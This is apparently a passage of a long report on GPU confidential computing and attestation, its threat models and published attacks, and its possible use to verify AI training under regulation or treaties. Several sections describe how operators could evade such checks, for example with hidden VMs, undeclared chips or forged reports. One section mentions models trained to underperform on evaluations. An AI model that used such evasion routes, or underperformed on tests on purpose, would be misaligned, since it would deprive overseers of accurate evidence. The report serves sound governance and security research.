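At two bytes each, the updates for a model with 41 billion weights take up 82 GB, or about 10 GB for each of eight GPUs. At about 10 GB/s, each GPU needs a second to send its share and another to receive the combined result. By this rough estimate, the transfers add at least 2 seconds to a step that took Asad and Grunseid 14 seconds without protection, not counting the network and the encryption between servers. Such a run might be possible, but it would be noticeably slower.

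The usual remedy would be to give the network card the same kind of direct, encrypted link that NVIDIA plans for the GPU, using a standard called TDISP. The card could then read GPU memory directly again. In mid-2026, Asad and Grunseid described this as a future direction for their system. Yin and Wang also left network traffic between servers out of their tests.

Even with faster links, the customer would still have a separate confidential VM on each server. The VMs would have to attest to each other and agree on keys before sharing any data, much as Meta's Orchestrator checks its GPU machines. An outside party checking the whole run would receive a separate set of reports from each server and need additional evidence that the servers were all working on the same model.

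## Against whom does the guarantee hold?

Confidential mode protects well against remote intruders, less well against a determined administrator, and little against someone who can open the server. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, divides attackers along similar lines: other tenants of the same server, malicious administrators, people with physical access, and the manufacturer and anyone able to coerce it. According to ANSSI, the chipmakers' promises do not cover physical attackers, manufacturers or those who can coerce them.

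### A remote intruder

An intruder who rents a VM on the same server as the hospital has to get past the ordinary separation between VMs before the encryption matters. ANSSI considers that separation adequate against another tenant, but still recommends confidential VMs because they make flaws in the separation harder to exploit.

The hospital's own software is probably an easier target. An intruder could use a bug in it to enter the confidential VM and, from there, reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues cite published attacks on NVIDIA GPUs that exploit shared caches or inject code. They note that these attacks typically assume the attacker already shares access to the GPU with the victim. On Azure's and Google's machines, where each VM has a whole GPU to itself, an outsider would have to break into the VM first.

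Attackers can also target the connection between the customer and the VM. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes a formal analysis (a mathematical check of a protocol's design) which showed in 2026 that an attacker could divert some attested connections to another machine. The flaw affected a protocol from Intel and a draft internet standard. Sardar and two colleagues then found a related weakness in products already in use, including Meta's Private Processing. The weakness was rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, and Trail of Bits had missed it in its audit of Private Processing.

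SC Media UK's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* also names Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, as affected. It reports that researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection and that none solved the problem.

Vendors and standards bodies have acknowledged the findings, and researchers have proposed at least two repairs. Sardar's group wants the server to attest after the two sides have set up their encrypted connection, and was still analyzing that design formally. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) presents TLSLatch, which ties attestation to the current connection without changes to the application. Its developers tested it on confidential VMs with processors from Hygon, a Chinese company.

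Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, is less worried about diversion, arguing that if the second machine runs the same approved software on genuine hardware, it should protect the data as well as the first. Diversion then does harm only if the attacker can physically tamper with the second machine. The argument is sound under its assumptions, but Sakurai sets aside bugs in the workload and unknown flaws in the TEE, either of which could also make the second machine unsafe.

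### A cloud administrator

Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect against an administrator who controls the host. ANSSI describes it as the only hardware-based protection available against administrators, but concludes that it is "not secure enough" against targeted, active attacks by a hostile one.

The best public evidence of what such an administrator can see on the GPU comes from the review by Gu and colleagues. They first tested the firewall that is supposed to hide the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The host reaches these registers through a 16-megabyte window on the PCIe bus. Their program read the whole window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential mode off and then on.

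With the mode off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned a value. With it on, 99.78 percent returned zero and 0.19 percent returned an error, but 1,042 locations still returned a value. The firewall hides nearly everything, as NVIDIA says. The host needs a few registers to manage the GPU, so some of the 1,042 are expected.

The count doesn't show whether any of the registers are dangerous, since one sensitive register would matter more than a thousand harmless ones. NVIDIA doesn't publish what the registers do, and Gu and colleagues asked it to explain the ones that remain exposed. Their scan tested only reading, so it doesn't show whether the host can change any of the values.

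The researchers then traced the data between the VM and the GPU and found six paths, each protected in its own way.

| Path | What Gu and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | The contents are encrypted, but the host can read and alter the bookkeeping around them. It could follow the activity and perhaps disturb the order of commands. |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | The data is encrypted, but the time a transfer takes can reveal its size. |
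| Notices of memory faults | The notices are encrypted. The host can see when a new one arrives, which the researchers rate as low risk. |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | The main channels are protected, but some control data for the channel that sets them up is not. |
| Wiping of freed memory | The host can't alter the commands, but it can read them and could tamper with the signals that report completion. |
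| CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running customers' programs | Unknown, because the software is closed. |

The confirmed leaks exposed metadata about the traffic, but no customer data or model weights. Metadata can still help an attacker. Before confidential mode, other researchers reconstructed neural networks by watching traffic on the memory and PCIe buses, though encryption now makes that much harder. Gu and colleagues blame the remaining leaks on older software that NVIDIA has to update piece by piece, and they recommend encrypting the metadata and hiding the differences in timing.

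The last row matters most to the hospital, because CUDA carries the scans, the weights and the program itself. The researchers saw CUDA's driver request encryption keys and call an encryption library, so it is reasonable to believe that it encrypts this data. But the part of the software that handles the data is closed, and they call their account of how it must work speculation. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security response team before publishing. The tests covered one H100 attached to one VM. They did not cover Blackwell or links between GPUs.

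The administrator can also attack the CPU's half of the protection. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a flaw called Fabricked let a malicious host read and change the memory of VMs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and forge their attestation reports, without physical access. The researchers who found the flaw say AMD has released a fix. SEV-SNP also protects the VM on Azure's H100 machine, so an Azure tenant would need a policy that rejects processors without the current firmware.

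Chipmakers don't accept responsibility for everything a hostile administrator can do. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to a research paper showing how a malicious hypervisor might learn about a VM's activity from features that manage shared cache and memory bandwidth. AMD considers all the techniques in the paper outside its threat model.

Customers can weaken the protection by using the cloud's other services. If the hospital's VM stores its results in the provider's database and its passwords in the provider's key service, the hospital has to trust the provider's whole environment and loses most of the benefit, according to ANSSI. ANSSI is also wary of ready-made "confidential services" because the provider controls them and customers cannot meaningfully attest them.

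### An operator with hands on the machine

The guarantee is weaker against an attacker with physical access to the server. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that in October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech used such access and a device costing under $1,000 to recover CPU attestation keys, and showed that unprotected GPU work could pass as protected.

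The attack did not require compromising the GPU, because only the CPU's report links a GPU to a particular VM (the binding problem described earlier). A relying party that accepted a forged CPU report could release its key to a machine with no protection at all.

Both CPU makers replied that this kind of attack lies outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research "does not change" the company's earlier statement saying so. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigation, for the same reason. A CPU maker may still fix a flaw that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack that needed physical access, for which the company released fixes in December 2025 as an extra layer of defense.

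NVIDIA excludes fewer physical attacks than Intel and AMD do. When it introduced confidential computing on the H100, it listed physical attacks among the risks that remain for ordinary VMs, and its white paper excludes only "sophisticated" ones. But the GPU depends on a CPU from Intel or AMD, so a customer who read only NVIDIA's white paper could expect protection that the CPU's maker does not offer.

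In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier rejects the chipmakers' reply. He argues that physical access is exactly what these protections are supposed to withstand, because they are meant to separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. ANSSI makes the related complaint that commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running on one's own premises, which would mean that it resists physical attack.

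The chipmakers can defend what they promised more easily than what customers were led to expect. AMD's technical documents contained the exclusion before 2025, but a hospital manager who had read that the cloud provider "cannot see" the data would probably have thought this covered the provider's technicians.

### Who vouches for the building?

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* separates three claims that discussions often merge: that the hardware isolates and encrypts a workload, that a report correctly identifies the software, and that somebody trustworthy has custody of the machine. Ordinary attestation covers the first two. Sakurai expects no robust hardware fix soon, because it would require changes inside the CPU, so for now defenders are trying to supply evidence of trustworthy custody.

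The simplest defense against physical attacks is to keep the server in a guarded building, and large cloud companies already restrict access to their data centers. But an ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether the server is in such a building.

Inventories are meant to close this gap. Apple, for example, keeps a ledger of the machines in its service. AMD can give a cloud company its own signing credentials, so that a report shows which cloud the processor belongs to. Intel has proposed certificates in which a machine's owner vouches for it. Each of these methods works only with its maker's own processors. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, designed TEE Anchor to work with Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

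In TEE Anchor, an organization reads the permanent identifier of each CPU it owns and signs a certificate containing it. The relying party checks the ordinary report, then accepts the machine only if the identifier behind that report matches the one in the organization's certificate. A thief who recovers a key from some other processor fails this test, because the chipmaker's certificate links the key to the processor it came from. The organization can also withdraw a machine itself, without waiting for the chipmaker. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

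Other schemes add a second root of trust. Data Center Execution Assurance ties the confidential VM's report to a TPM on the host that is certified by the cloud company. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own and that each request to one takes 300 to 550 milliseconds. Apple's rule of two independent vendors is also meant to make one stolen key insufficient.

All these measures work against outsiders and against employees who act without the company's approval, but most work only if the company is honest, as Sakurai openly states. His threat model excludes anyone with physical access to the company's own machines, so the claim rests entirely on the company's word.

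The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by spreading that trust across several independent organizations, which keep a shared, append-only registry linking processors to physical locations. Before adding a machine, they can require that members witness it in person or that it carry tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority has to approve. Sakurai considers this costly. That is a fair objection for a hospital choosing a cloud, since the provider's own certificate would usually be enough.

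### A state

A government can act as any of the attackers above. It can hire intruders, or order a cloud company within its territory to let its technicians into the server room. ANSSI's last category adds the power to obtain the private keys built into chips, either from the manufacturer or from its supply chain. The vendors' threat models exclude this, since all of their protection assumes that the manufacturer can be trusted.

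A government cannot easily rely on outside certification either. ANSSI notes that the Common Criteria, the international scheme for evaluating security products, has no profile for the kind of remote execution that confidential computing is meant to provide. ANSSI advises anyone worried about targeted attacks by a cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or to run their own hardware under physical guard. For highly sensitive data, it also advises considering the whole supply chain. SC Media UK reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, also questions whether the technology can give Europe real independence from foreign suppliers.

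NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies. A European hospital may accept that, but a rival government would have to trust, with no technical means of checking, that the US government had not compelled any of them to sign something false.

### When the operator may be the cheat

The reply that physical attacks are out of scope makes sense for a cloud customer. Microsoft or Google would gain little from one hospital's scans and could lose a large business if caught taking them. The company also wants to stop a rogue technician as much as the hospital does, so its guards, cameras and inventories protect the customer, even though the customer never sees them.

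Now suppose two governments agree to limit the training of powerful AI models and use GPU attestation to check each other's data centers. The operator of each data center may want to hide a prohibited training run, and it has unlimited access to the servers and employs the guards. The verifier is in a worse position than the hospital because nobody on the premises shares its interest.

| Measure | Cloud customer with an honest provider | Verifier who suspects the operator |
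|---|---|---|
| Guarded building | Keeps most attackers away from the servers | Gives the suspect privacy to work on them |
| Owner's inventory of chips | Exposes a machine from outside the fleet | Can list machines that the suspect has tampered with |
| Jointly run registry | Adds outside confirmation of where a machine is | Helps if the verifier's own people take part and can come back |
| Second root of trust | Makes one stolen key insufficient | Helps only if the suspect cannot tamper with the second device as well |
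| Reputation | Makes an attack by the company itself unlikely | May count for less than a military or commercial advantage |

The operator may own the VM as well as the building. The vendors' model assumes that the VM belongs to the victim and that everything inside it is trusted. Under a treaty, the operator would be the suspect, and it might write the software, start the VM and log in to it. It would then have direct access to the GPU without having to break in, as an outside intruder would. The verifier would have to approve the VM's software in advance and rely on the CPU's report as evidence that the operator was running that software, but the 2025 attack undermined that report.

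Some of the defenses carry over. If the verifier checks each CPU's identifier against a list, a key recovered from one CPU can forge reports for only that CPU. Without the list, a single key could be enough to forge reports for every server. With it, a cheat with 1,000 servers would have to recover a key from each one whose report it wanted to fake, which would involve more staff who might talk about it. That is a real obstacle to disguising a large training run, but a minor one to disguising a handful of servers.

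The verifier could also replace the operator's physical security with its own. Its inspectors could record each server when it arrives, put tamper-evident seals on it, and return without warning to check the seals. Physical attacks would then be difficult for the same reason as in a commercial data center, except that the guards would answer to the verifier. The operator would have to accept foreign inspectors in its server rooms, which is a far bigger concession than sending signed reports over the internet.

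## What could a regulator learn from these reports?

Suppose a regulator has to enforce a rule on AI training, and a company sends it a report from one H100 and a TDX quote from the CPU in the same machine. Both contain the regulator's nonce, the signatures are valid, and the measurements match their reference values. The table lists eight things the regulator might want to know.

| Question | What the H100's report shows | What the CPU's report shows | Does that settle it? |
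|---|---|---|---|
| Is the chip genuine? | Certificates leading up to NVIDIA | Certificates leading up to Intel | Yes, for a regulator that trusts both companies |
| Which firmware is it running? | Driver and VBIOS versions, and 64 measurements | Hashes of the TDX module and the VM's firmware | Yes, although NVIDIA does not explain most of the 64 measurements |
| Which mode is it in? | Measurements that cover the confidential-mode setting | Whether the host can debug the VM | Yes, but the regulator has to infer the GPU's mode from the matching measurements |
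| Which program is it running? | Nothing | Measurements of the VM's software | Only if the regulator has examined that software and nobody can change it after startup |
| Whose chip is it? | An identity unique to the GPU | An identity unique to the CPU | Not without a register that links chips to owners |
| Where is it? | Nothing | Nothing | Not without timed tests from servers in known places |
| How many other chips is it working with? | Nothing | Nothing, unless software in the VM adds a list of GPUs | Partly, for chips that the company declares, but not for chips that it hides |
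| How much training has it done? | Nothing | Nothing | No. Approved software could keep a count, but a tamper-resistant meter on the chip needs more research |

A cloud customer needs the first three answers before it sends any data, but rules on AI are more likely to depend on the last four questions. The EU AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a round figure for a data-center GPU, 10,000 GPUs would pass that threshold in about 12 days, while one report covers one of those GPUs at one moment.

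*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, notes that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between GPUs. But full confidential mode switches such counters off, so the setting that best protects the customer also removes the figures a regulator would most like to see. A future chip could keep the counters running and show them only to the component that signs reports, but that would be a new design.

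Ownership is an easier question. An H100 keeps the same identity certificate for life, so a regulator that recorded each chip's identifier at its first sale could recognize the chip in any later report. Ansari rates a chip registry as near-term, meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

To answer the question about the program, the regulator would have to know what the hash in the CPU's report stands for. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests writing the regulator's requirements into the software itself. Every request to the model would have to pass through a safety filter, and every run would leave an entry in a log that nobody can quietly edit. The regulator would then check that the approved software was running, without reading anyone's conversations. (She wrote the post as a fellow of the Machine Intelligence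 Research Institute, or MIRI, an American nonprofit, and it does not necessarily reflect the institute's views.)

The idea depends on linking the hash to the source code that the regulator reviewed, and Gloria Z says that programs outsiders can rebuild exactly are still uncommon. She also sees a conflict with companies' trade secrets. A regulator that sees only part of the code might not be able to judge whether the software follows the rules.

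### What a missing report means

An H100 doesn't have to produce a report, and when a cloud tenant requests one, nobody sends it to a government. A company that wanted to run a prohibited training job could leave confidential mode off and never request a report. The chips would train just as well, and somewhat faster. Without a report, a regulator can't tell whether a chip is idle, broken, doing lawful work in ordinary mode, or being used to break the rules.

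A missing report doesn't harm the hospital, because its key server withholds the key until a good report arrives. The regulator has nothing similar to withhold, since the company already has the chips, the data and the model.

Offline licensing, which the H100 lacks, would let the regulator withhold a license from a chip that stopped reporting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes chips that compute only while they hold a valid license. In a RAND version that Ansari summarizes, a GPU whose license has expired falls back to 1 percent of its performance, so a chip denied renewal would soon become nearly useless.

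Even accurate reports can miss a workload. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second confidential VM on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring. The approved VM would not detect it, because the two VMs are isolated from each other. On a server with eight H100s, the second VM could use a GPU that the company had not declared.

She estimates how much this matters for a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the company diverts 1 percent of the computing power to hidden work, that work runs at 10¹⁷ operations per second. In about 100 days it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed. The regulator would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' activity to rule this out.

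*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, splits verification into four parts. A verifier has to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centers did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data center. Attestation can help with the first two. It is much weaker on the others because a signed report is evidence only about the chip that signed it.

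A chip could send accurate reports every week and still do other work in between. An H100 computes the same attestation key each time it starts with the same firmware, so a verifier can't detect a restart from the key. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the system a password when it starts, which it stores only in memory. If the system can still provide the password when the verifier asks for it later, it has been running without a break. Software in a confidential VM could probably do this today, but the regulator would have to require it.

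### Where is the chip?

A location check doesn't need a GPS receiver. A server in a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond and nothing travels faster, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* satisfies

*d* ≤ 150 × *t* kilometers

An answer within 5 milliseconds places the chip within 750 kilometers of the server. Real networks are slower than light in a vacuum, so the chip is usually much closer than that. A dishonest owner can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so the test can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away.

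Ansari cites Brass and Aarne's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates the software version of this method as near-term. Hardware versions with strong protection against tampering still need research.

This method needs only two parts of GPU attestation, the nonce and the signature that ties the answer to one chip, and not the 64 measurements or confidential mode. Timing an ordinary attestation report would be of little use, though, because every millisecond the chip spends preparing its answer adds 150 kilometers to the possible distance, and collecting the evidence for a report can take many seconds. The chip would need a much quicker way to sign. The test also depends on the private key staying in the chip, since an attacker who extracted it could answer from anywhere.

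NVIDIA has built software along these lines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately but had not yet released it. Customers would choose whether to install it. The software would use the GPU's confidential computing features and estimate the chip's location, roughly to the country, from the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers. It was to be available first on Blackwell chips, which have stronger attestation features than earlier generations. Attestation would certify the chip's identity, so that another machine could not answer in its place.

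An honest customer could use such software to show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler would not install it. A missing response is therefore suspicious only if every owner is required to respond.

As introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location verification on exported advanced chips within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report chips that turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

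The bill allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, so a timed and signed answer from the chip would be one way to comply, though the bill does not require GPU attestation. Compliance would use only the chip's identity from the report, not the firmware versions, measurements or anything else in it. An exporter could comply without the regulator learning anything about what the chip computes.

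### Testing a model without seeing it

Outside evaluators usually get what Ben Harack, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls black-box access. They can question a model and read its answers, but can't examine its weights or training data. In *AI Verification*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Harack (2026) explains why each side has information it wants to keep from the other. The company fears that its model will leak. The evaluator may have test questions about biological weapons that would be dangerous to publish, and a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass them.

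Baker and colleagues describe how a TEE can act as the go-between:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and both inspect its code.
2. Each side encrypts its own data and releases it only to that program on specific hardware. The company supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the questions.
3. The program runs the model on the questions inside the TEE.
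4. The hardware signs the result, confirming that it came from the agreed program.

The attestation report serves the same purpose here as in the hospital's case, but for two parties that distrust each other as well as the operator. Baker and colleagues add some safeguards. If the program outputs only "pass" or "fail", an evaluator can hardly use it to extract the weights. The program can also let the evaluator's test run the model without reading individual weights. Showing the company more of the test would reassure it further but make cheating easier.

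The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology. According to Harack, the partners showed that they could inspect code together and then run it on private data from several organizations, without any organization revealing its data to the others. Baker and colleagues mention confidential computing implementations from NVIDIA, Huawei, Graphcore and Google, and write that the institute used "some of these implementations" in the pilot. Neither account covers the model's test results or how much the protection slowed the test.

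Harack thinks the partners' approach "could be applied at scale today". The pilot is good evidence that cooperating organizations can carry out the procedure, but weaker evidence that it would work at scale. None of the partners was trying to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect current versions of the hardware to be hackable, which matters more if the machine's owner has a reason to falsify the result.

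Researchers have also proposed attested audits, in which the signed result would include a hash of the model's weights along with the test and the score. A customer or regulator could later request the hash of the model a confidential VM was serving and check that it matched the one in the audit. Gloria Z reports that researchers have demonstrated such verification protocols with a small model running inside a CPU's TEE, but have not yet tested them on the largest models or in commercial services.

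She also warns that a poorly designed hashing procedure can undermine the link even if the hash function itself is secure. If the program doesn't fix the order in which it reads the weights, two quite different models could have the same hash. The same could happen if the program computes the hash too early, because many services convert the weights to a more compact format while loading them.

An attested audit shows that the test ran as described, but not that the test is a good one. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that designing tests that work on a model trained to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. Hardware might help by showing that no such training took place, but they think that would be hard to do without revealing private details.

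### Is confidential computing enough to begin with?

Harack argues that confidential computing "is probably enough to get us started with verification". The industry already supports it, including on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and companies have commercial reasons to use it. With it, a developer could show a regulator that its training data contains no dangerous knowledge, or let auditors examine a model in more depth than black-box access allows. He considers it good enough for cases of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models.

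Confidential computing was not designed to withstand the United States or China, and he thinks it would be foolish to bet against either if it tried hard to break in. For agreements between them, he proposes a more secure system. The chips would produce cryptographic commitments, which identify the data they processed without revealing it. The owner would later bring the data to a neutral data center that both sides oversee, where the verifier could confirm that the data matched the commitments and run its tests.

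Ansari is more cautious. He rates commercial remote attestation as near-term, but classifies its use to verify AI workloads for governance as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. He gives on-chip metering of training the same rating. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such governance features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. He worries that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make any requirement harder to impose.

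One of his reasons is out of date. In April 2026 he wrote, citing a 2025 report, that confidential computing on GPUs does not support several GPUs at once. Blackwell servers can already protect eight GPUs in one VM, but a frontier training run uses far more, so the correction does not change his rating. He based the rating on a review of published work, taking the more conservative view when sources disagreed, and not on hardware tests.

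Harack and Ansari disagree less than their wording suggests, because they consider different situations. Harack's examples involve a company that volunteers its machines to prove something, while Ansari asks whether a regulator could rely on the same technology when the company doesn't cooperate.

Ansari also sorts possible cheaters by what they can do. A company trying to avoid a licensing fee would mostly attack the software, for example by altering firmware, and secure boot already defends against that. Well-funded non-state groups could use commercial laboratory tools to extract keys or disturb a chip's calculations. A state could open chips and edit their circuits, but only one at a time, which is impractical for thousands. The greater danger is that a state inserts a back door at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run.

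He concludes that a governance mechanism can be breakable as long as it makes cheating cost more than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and leaves detectable traces if a state attacks its own chips. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. An H100 report does little to reveal a state's attack, because it doesn't show whether someone has opened the server.

### Secure boot as the requirement

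Baker and colleagues require secure boot and a private key that the owner can't read or overwrite, and tampering with either must leave evidence. Confidential computing would help, they write, but the verifier could do without it, contrary to the common assumption that it is the essential feature.

Their reasoning starts from what a regulator needs. Confidential mode keeps the operator out of the customer's work. A regulator instead needs the chip to keep a record of that work, even when the customer and the operator would rather it didn't. If secure boot guarantees that only certain firmware will ever run, that firmware can do the recording. In outline, the scheme works as follows:

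1. When the company loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model) and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The firmware or operating system compares this with the code and with how data moves through the chips. In training, for example, the weights take part in the operations in which GPUs combine their results.
3. The system tests whether the model meets the rules, or signs a record that lets the verifier test it later.
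4. The system keeps a count of the certificates it has issued in storage that the owner can't edit, so the owner can't secretly delete one.

Checking the declaration in step 2 is an unsolved problem, because a company could disguise its weights or data as something else. It could also mix in chips that don't follow the scheme and use them to pass data along without a record. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose that compliant chips require a certificate from every other chip in the cluster before exchanging data with it.

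An H100 already has secure boot and a private key for signing statements. But NVIDIA's firmware doesn't record customers' workloads, and NVIDIA, not the regulator, decides which firmware to approve. If NVIDIA released firmware that recorded workloads, the regulator would still need the attestation report to confirm that a chip was running it and not an older signed version. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier who does not trust the manufacturer might take over firmware approval by revoking the manufacturer's keys.

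They doubt that today's chips are secure enough for these uses. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. Security experts they consulted said that hardware companies rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Security features can also slow a chip down, and manufacturers compete on speed.

Their paper also criticizes NVIDIA's GPUs for lacking a region reserved for security, citing the GSP, which handles more than security. The H100 has separate security processors, the FSP and SEC2, so the criticism seems too strong. Still, outsiders can't judge how well those processors are isolated while their firmware is closed.

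If a chip's verification feature has a flaw that new firmware can't fix, the owner has to replace the whole chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They therefore treat on-chip features as one of six layers of verification. The others are network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect violations without the others, so a regulator would not have to rely entirely on NVIDIA's keys.

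### A second processor in a sealed box

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose moving verification from the AI chip to a separate chip, the guarantee processor. Their design, a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its private keys, and it could also be set to disable the AI chip permanently.

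A separate chip could be easier to trust than NVIDIA's GPUs, which are extremely complex and run closed firmware. A guarantee processor could be much simpler and have an open-source design that every government could examine. Processors in different enclosures would communicate over authenticated links and combine their records, so a developer could prove that it had trained a model with less than a given amount of computation without revealing the exact amount. Confidential mode can't produce such a proof.

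Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish between claims about past work and promises about future work. For claims about the past, it is enough that tampering with many devices would leave visible traces. This is not enough for promises about the future, because the owner could openly break the seal and keep computing. The device must therefore disable the chip before the attacker can bypass the rules.

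They want the system ready for large-scale use by 2027 so that it can go into the data centers now under construction. They estimate that new AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published, that would happen between about 2029 and 2033. They therefore look for ways to retrofit existing machines. One option is to replace the network card, which already sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Another is new firmware that makes an ordinary chip request permission periodically, although its security would depend on the hardware already in the chip.

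Petrie and colleagues see confidential computing as an early step toward flexHEG. Companies wanted better protection for their models and data, and their demand funded encryption and attestation on GPUs. Further demand, along with export controls, could drive development of the next parts of flexHEG.

The two technologies may also conflict. One cheap way to monitor a GPU is to plug a device into a spare slot in the server and have it read the GPU's memory directly. Petrie and Aarne note that confidential mode blocks this kind of access by outside devices. NVIDIA would have to make an exception for the monitoring device.

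No one has built a complete flexHEG device. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. O'Gara and colleagues say that protecting any such mechanism against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, is still an open challenge.

### Can rivals verify without trusting any chip?

Two papers from MIRI, both about agreements between rival states, reach different conclusions about whether to build on TEEs. Gloria Z would build on them because companies already sell private AI services that prove to customers which software is running, and a regulator could reuse much of that work. She thinks most of the known security problems can be fixed. The hardest, in her view, are proving that the reports account for all the computing power and trusting the few companies that put the keys in the chips. She recommends open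 chip designs so that outsiders can examine the parts that matter.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, Cankaya recommends giving up on chips that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have shown that someone in a factory can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon. Because this adds no circuits, it is almost impossible to find even under an electron microscope. He writes that nuclear arms control experts spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

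His system would collect its evidence from the cables, using these steps:

1. The verifier installs taps on the links between the AI servers and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends out only the hashes.
2. A simple glass splitter gives the owner an exact copy of what the tap sends, so the owner can confirm that it contains no secrets.
3. The owner keeps the original traffic, or a way to reproduce it.
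4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner supplies the matching data to a sealed room in its own building.
5. In that room, computers belonging to each side rerun the work and check whether it followed the rules. The result leaves the room only if both sides' computers agree.

Each side trusts only the computers it made itself. The parts both must trust, such as the splitters, are simple enough to inspect under a microscope.

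Cankaya doesn't aim to make cheating impossible. He assumes that a state which stays in the agreement wants to hide its violations, so it is enough that

probability of detection × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating

If 1 percent of the recorded jobs broke the rules, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. To deter anyone, the checks must also recognize a violation and distinguish it from a technical fault, and Cankaya does not specify how to settle disputes over which one occurred. His system also needs guards, sensors and inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps.

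GPU attestation has almost no role in this design. Cankaya accepts hardware signing keys as an extra layer of defense but won't rely on them alone. Confidential mode could even make such a system harder to run. Baker and colleagues point out that if AI chips encrypt the data they exchange, a network tap between them records only ciphertext. They suggest that the owner disclose some keys, but only to chips under its own supervision. Alternatively, the owner could leave confidential mode off in normal operation and switch it on for occasional tests on a small share of its machines.
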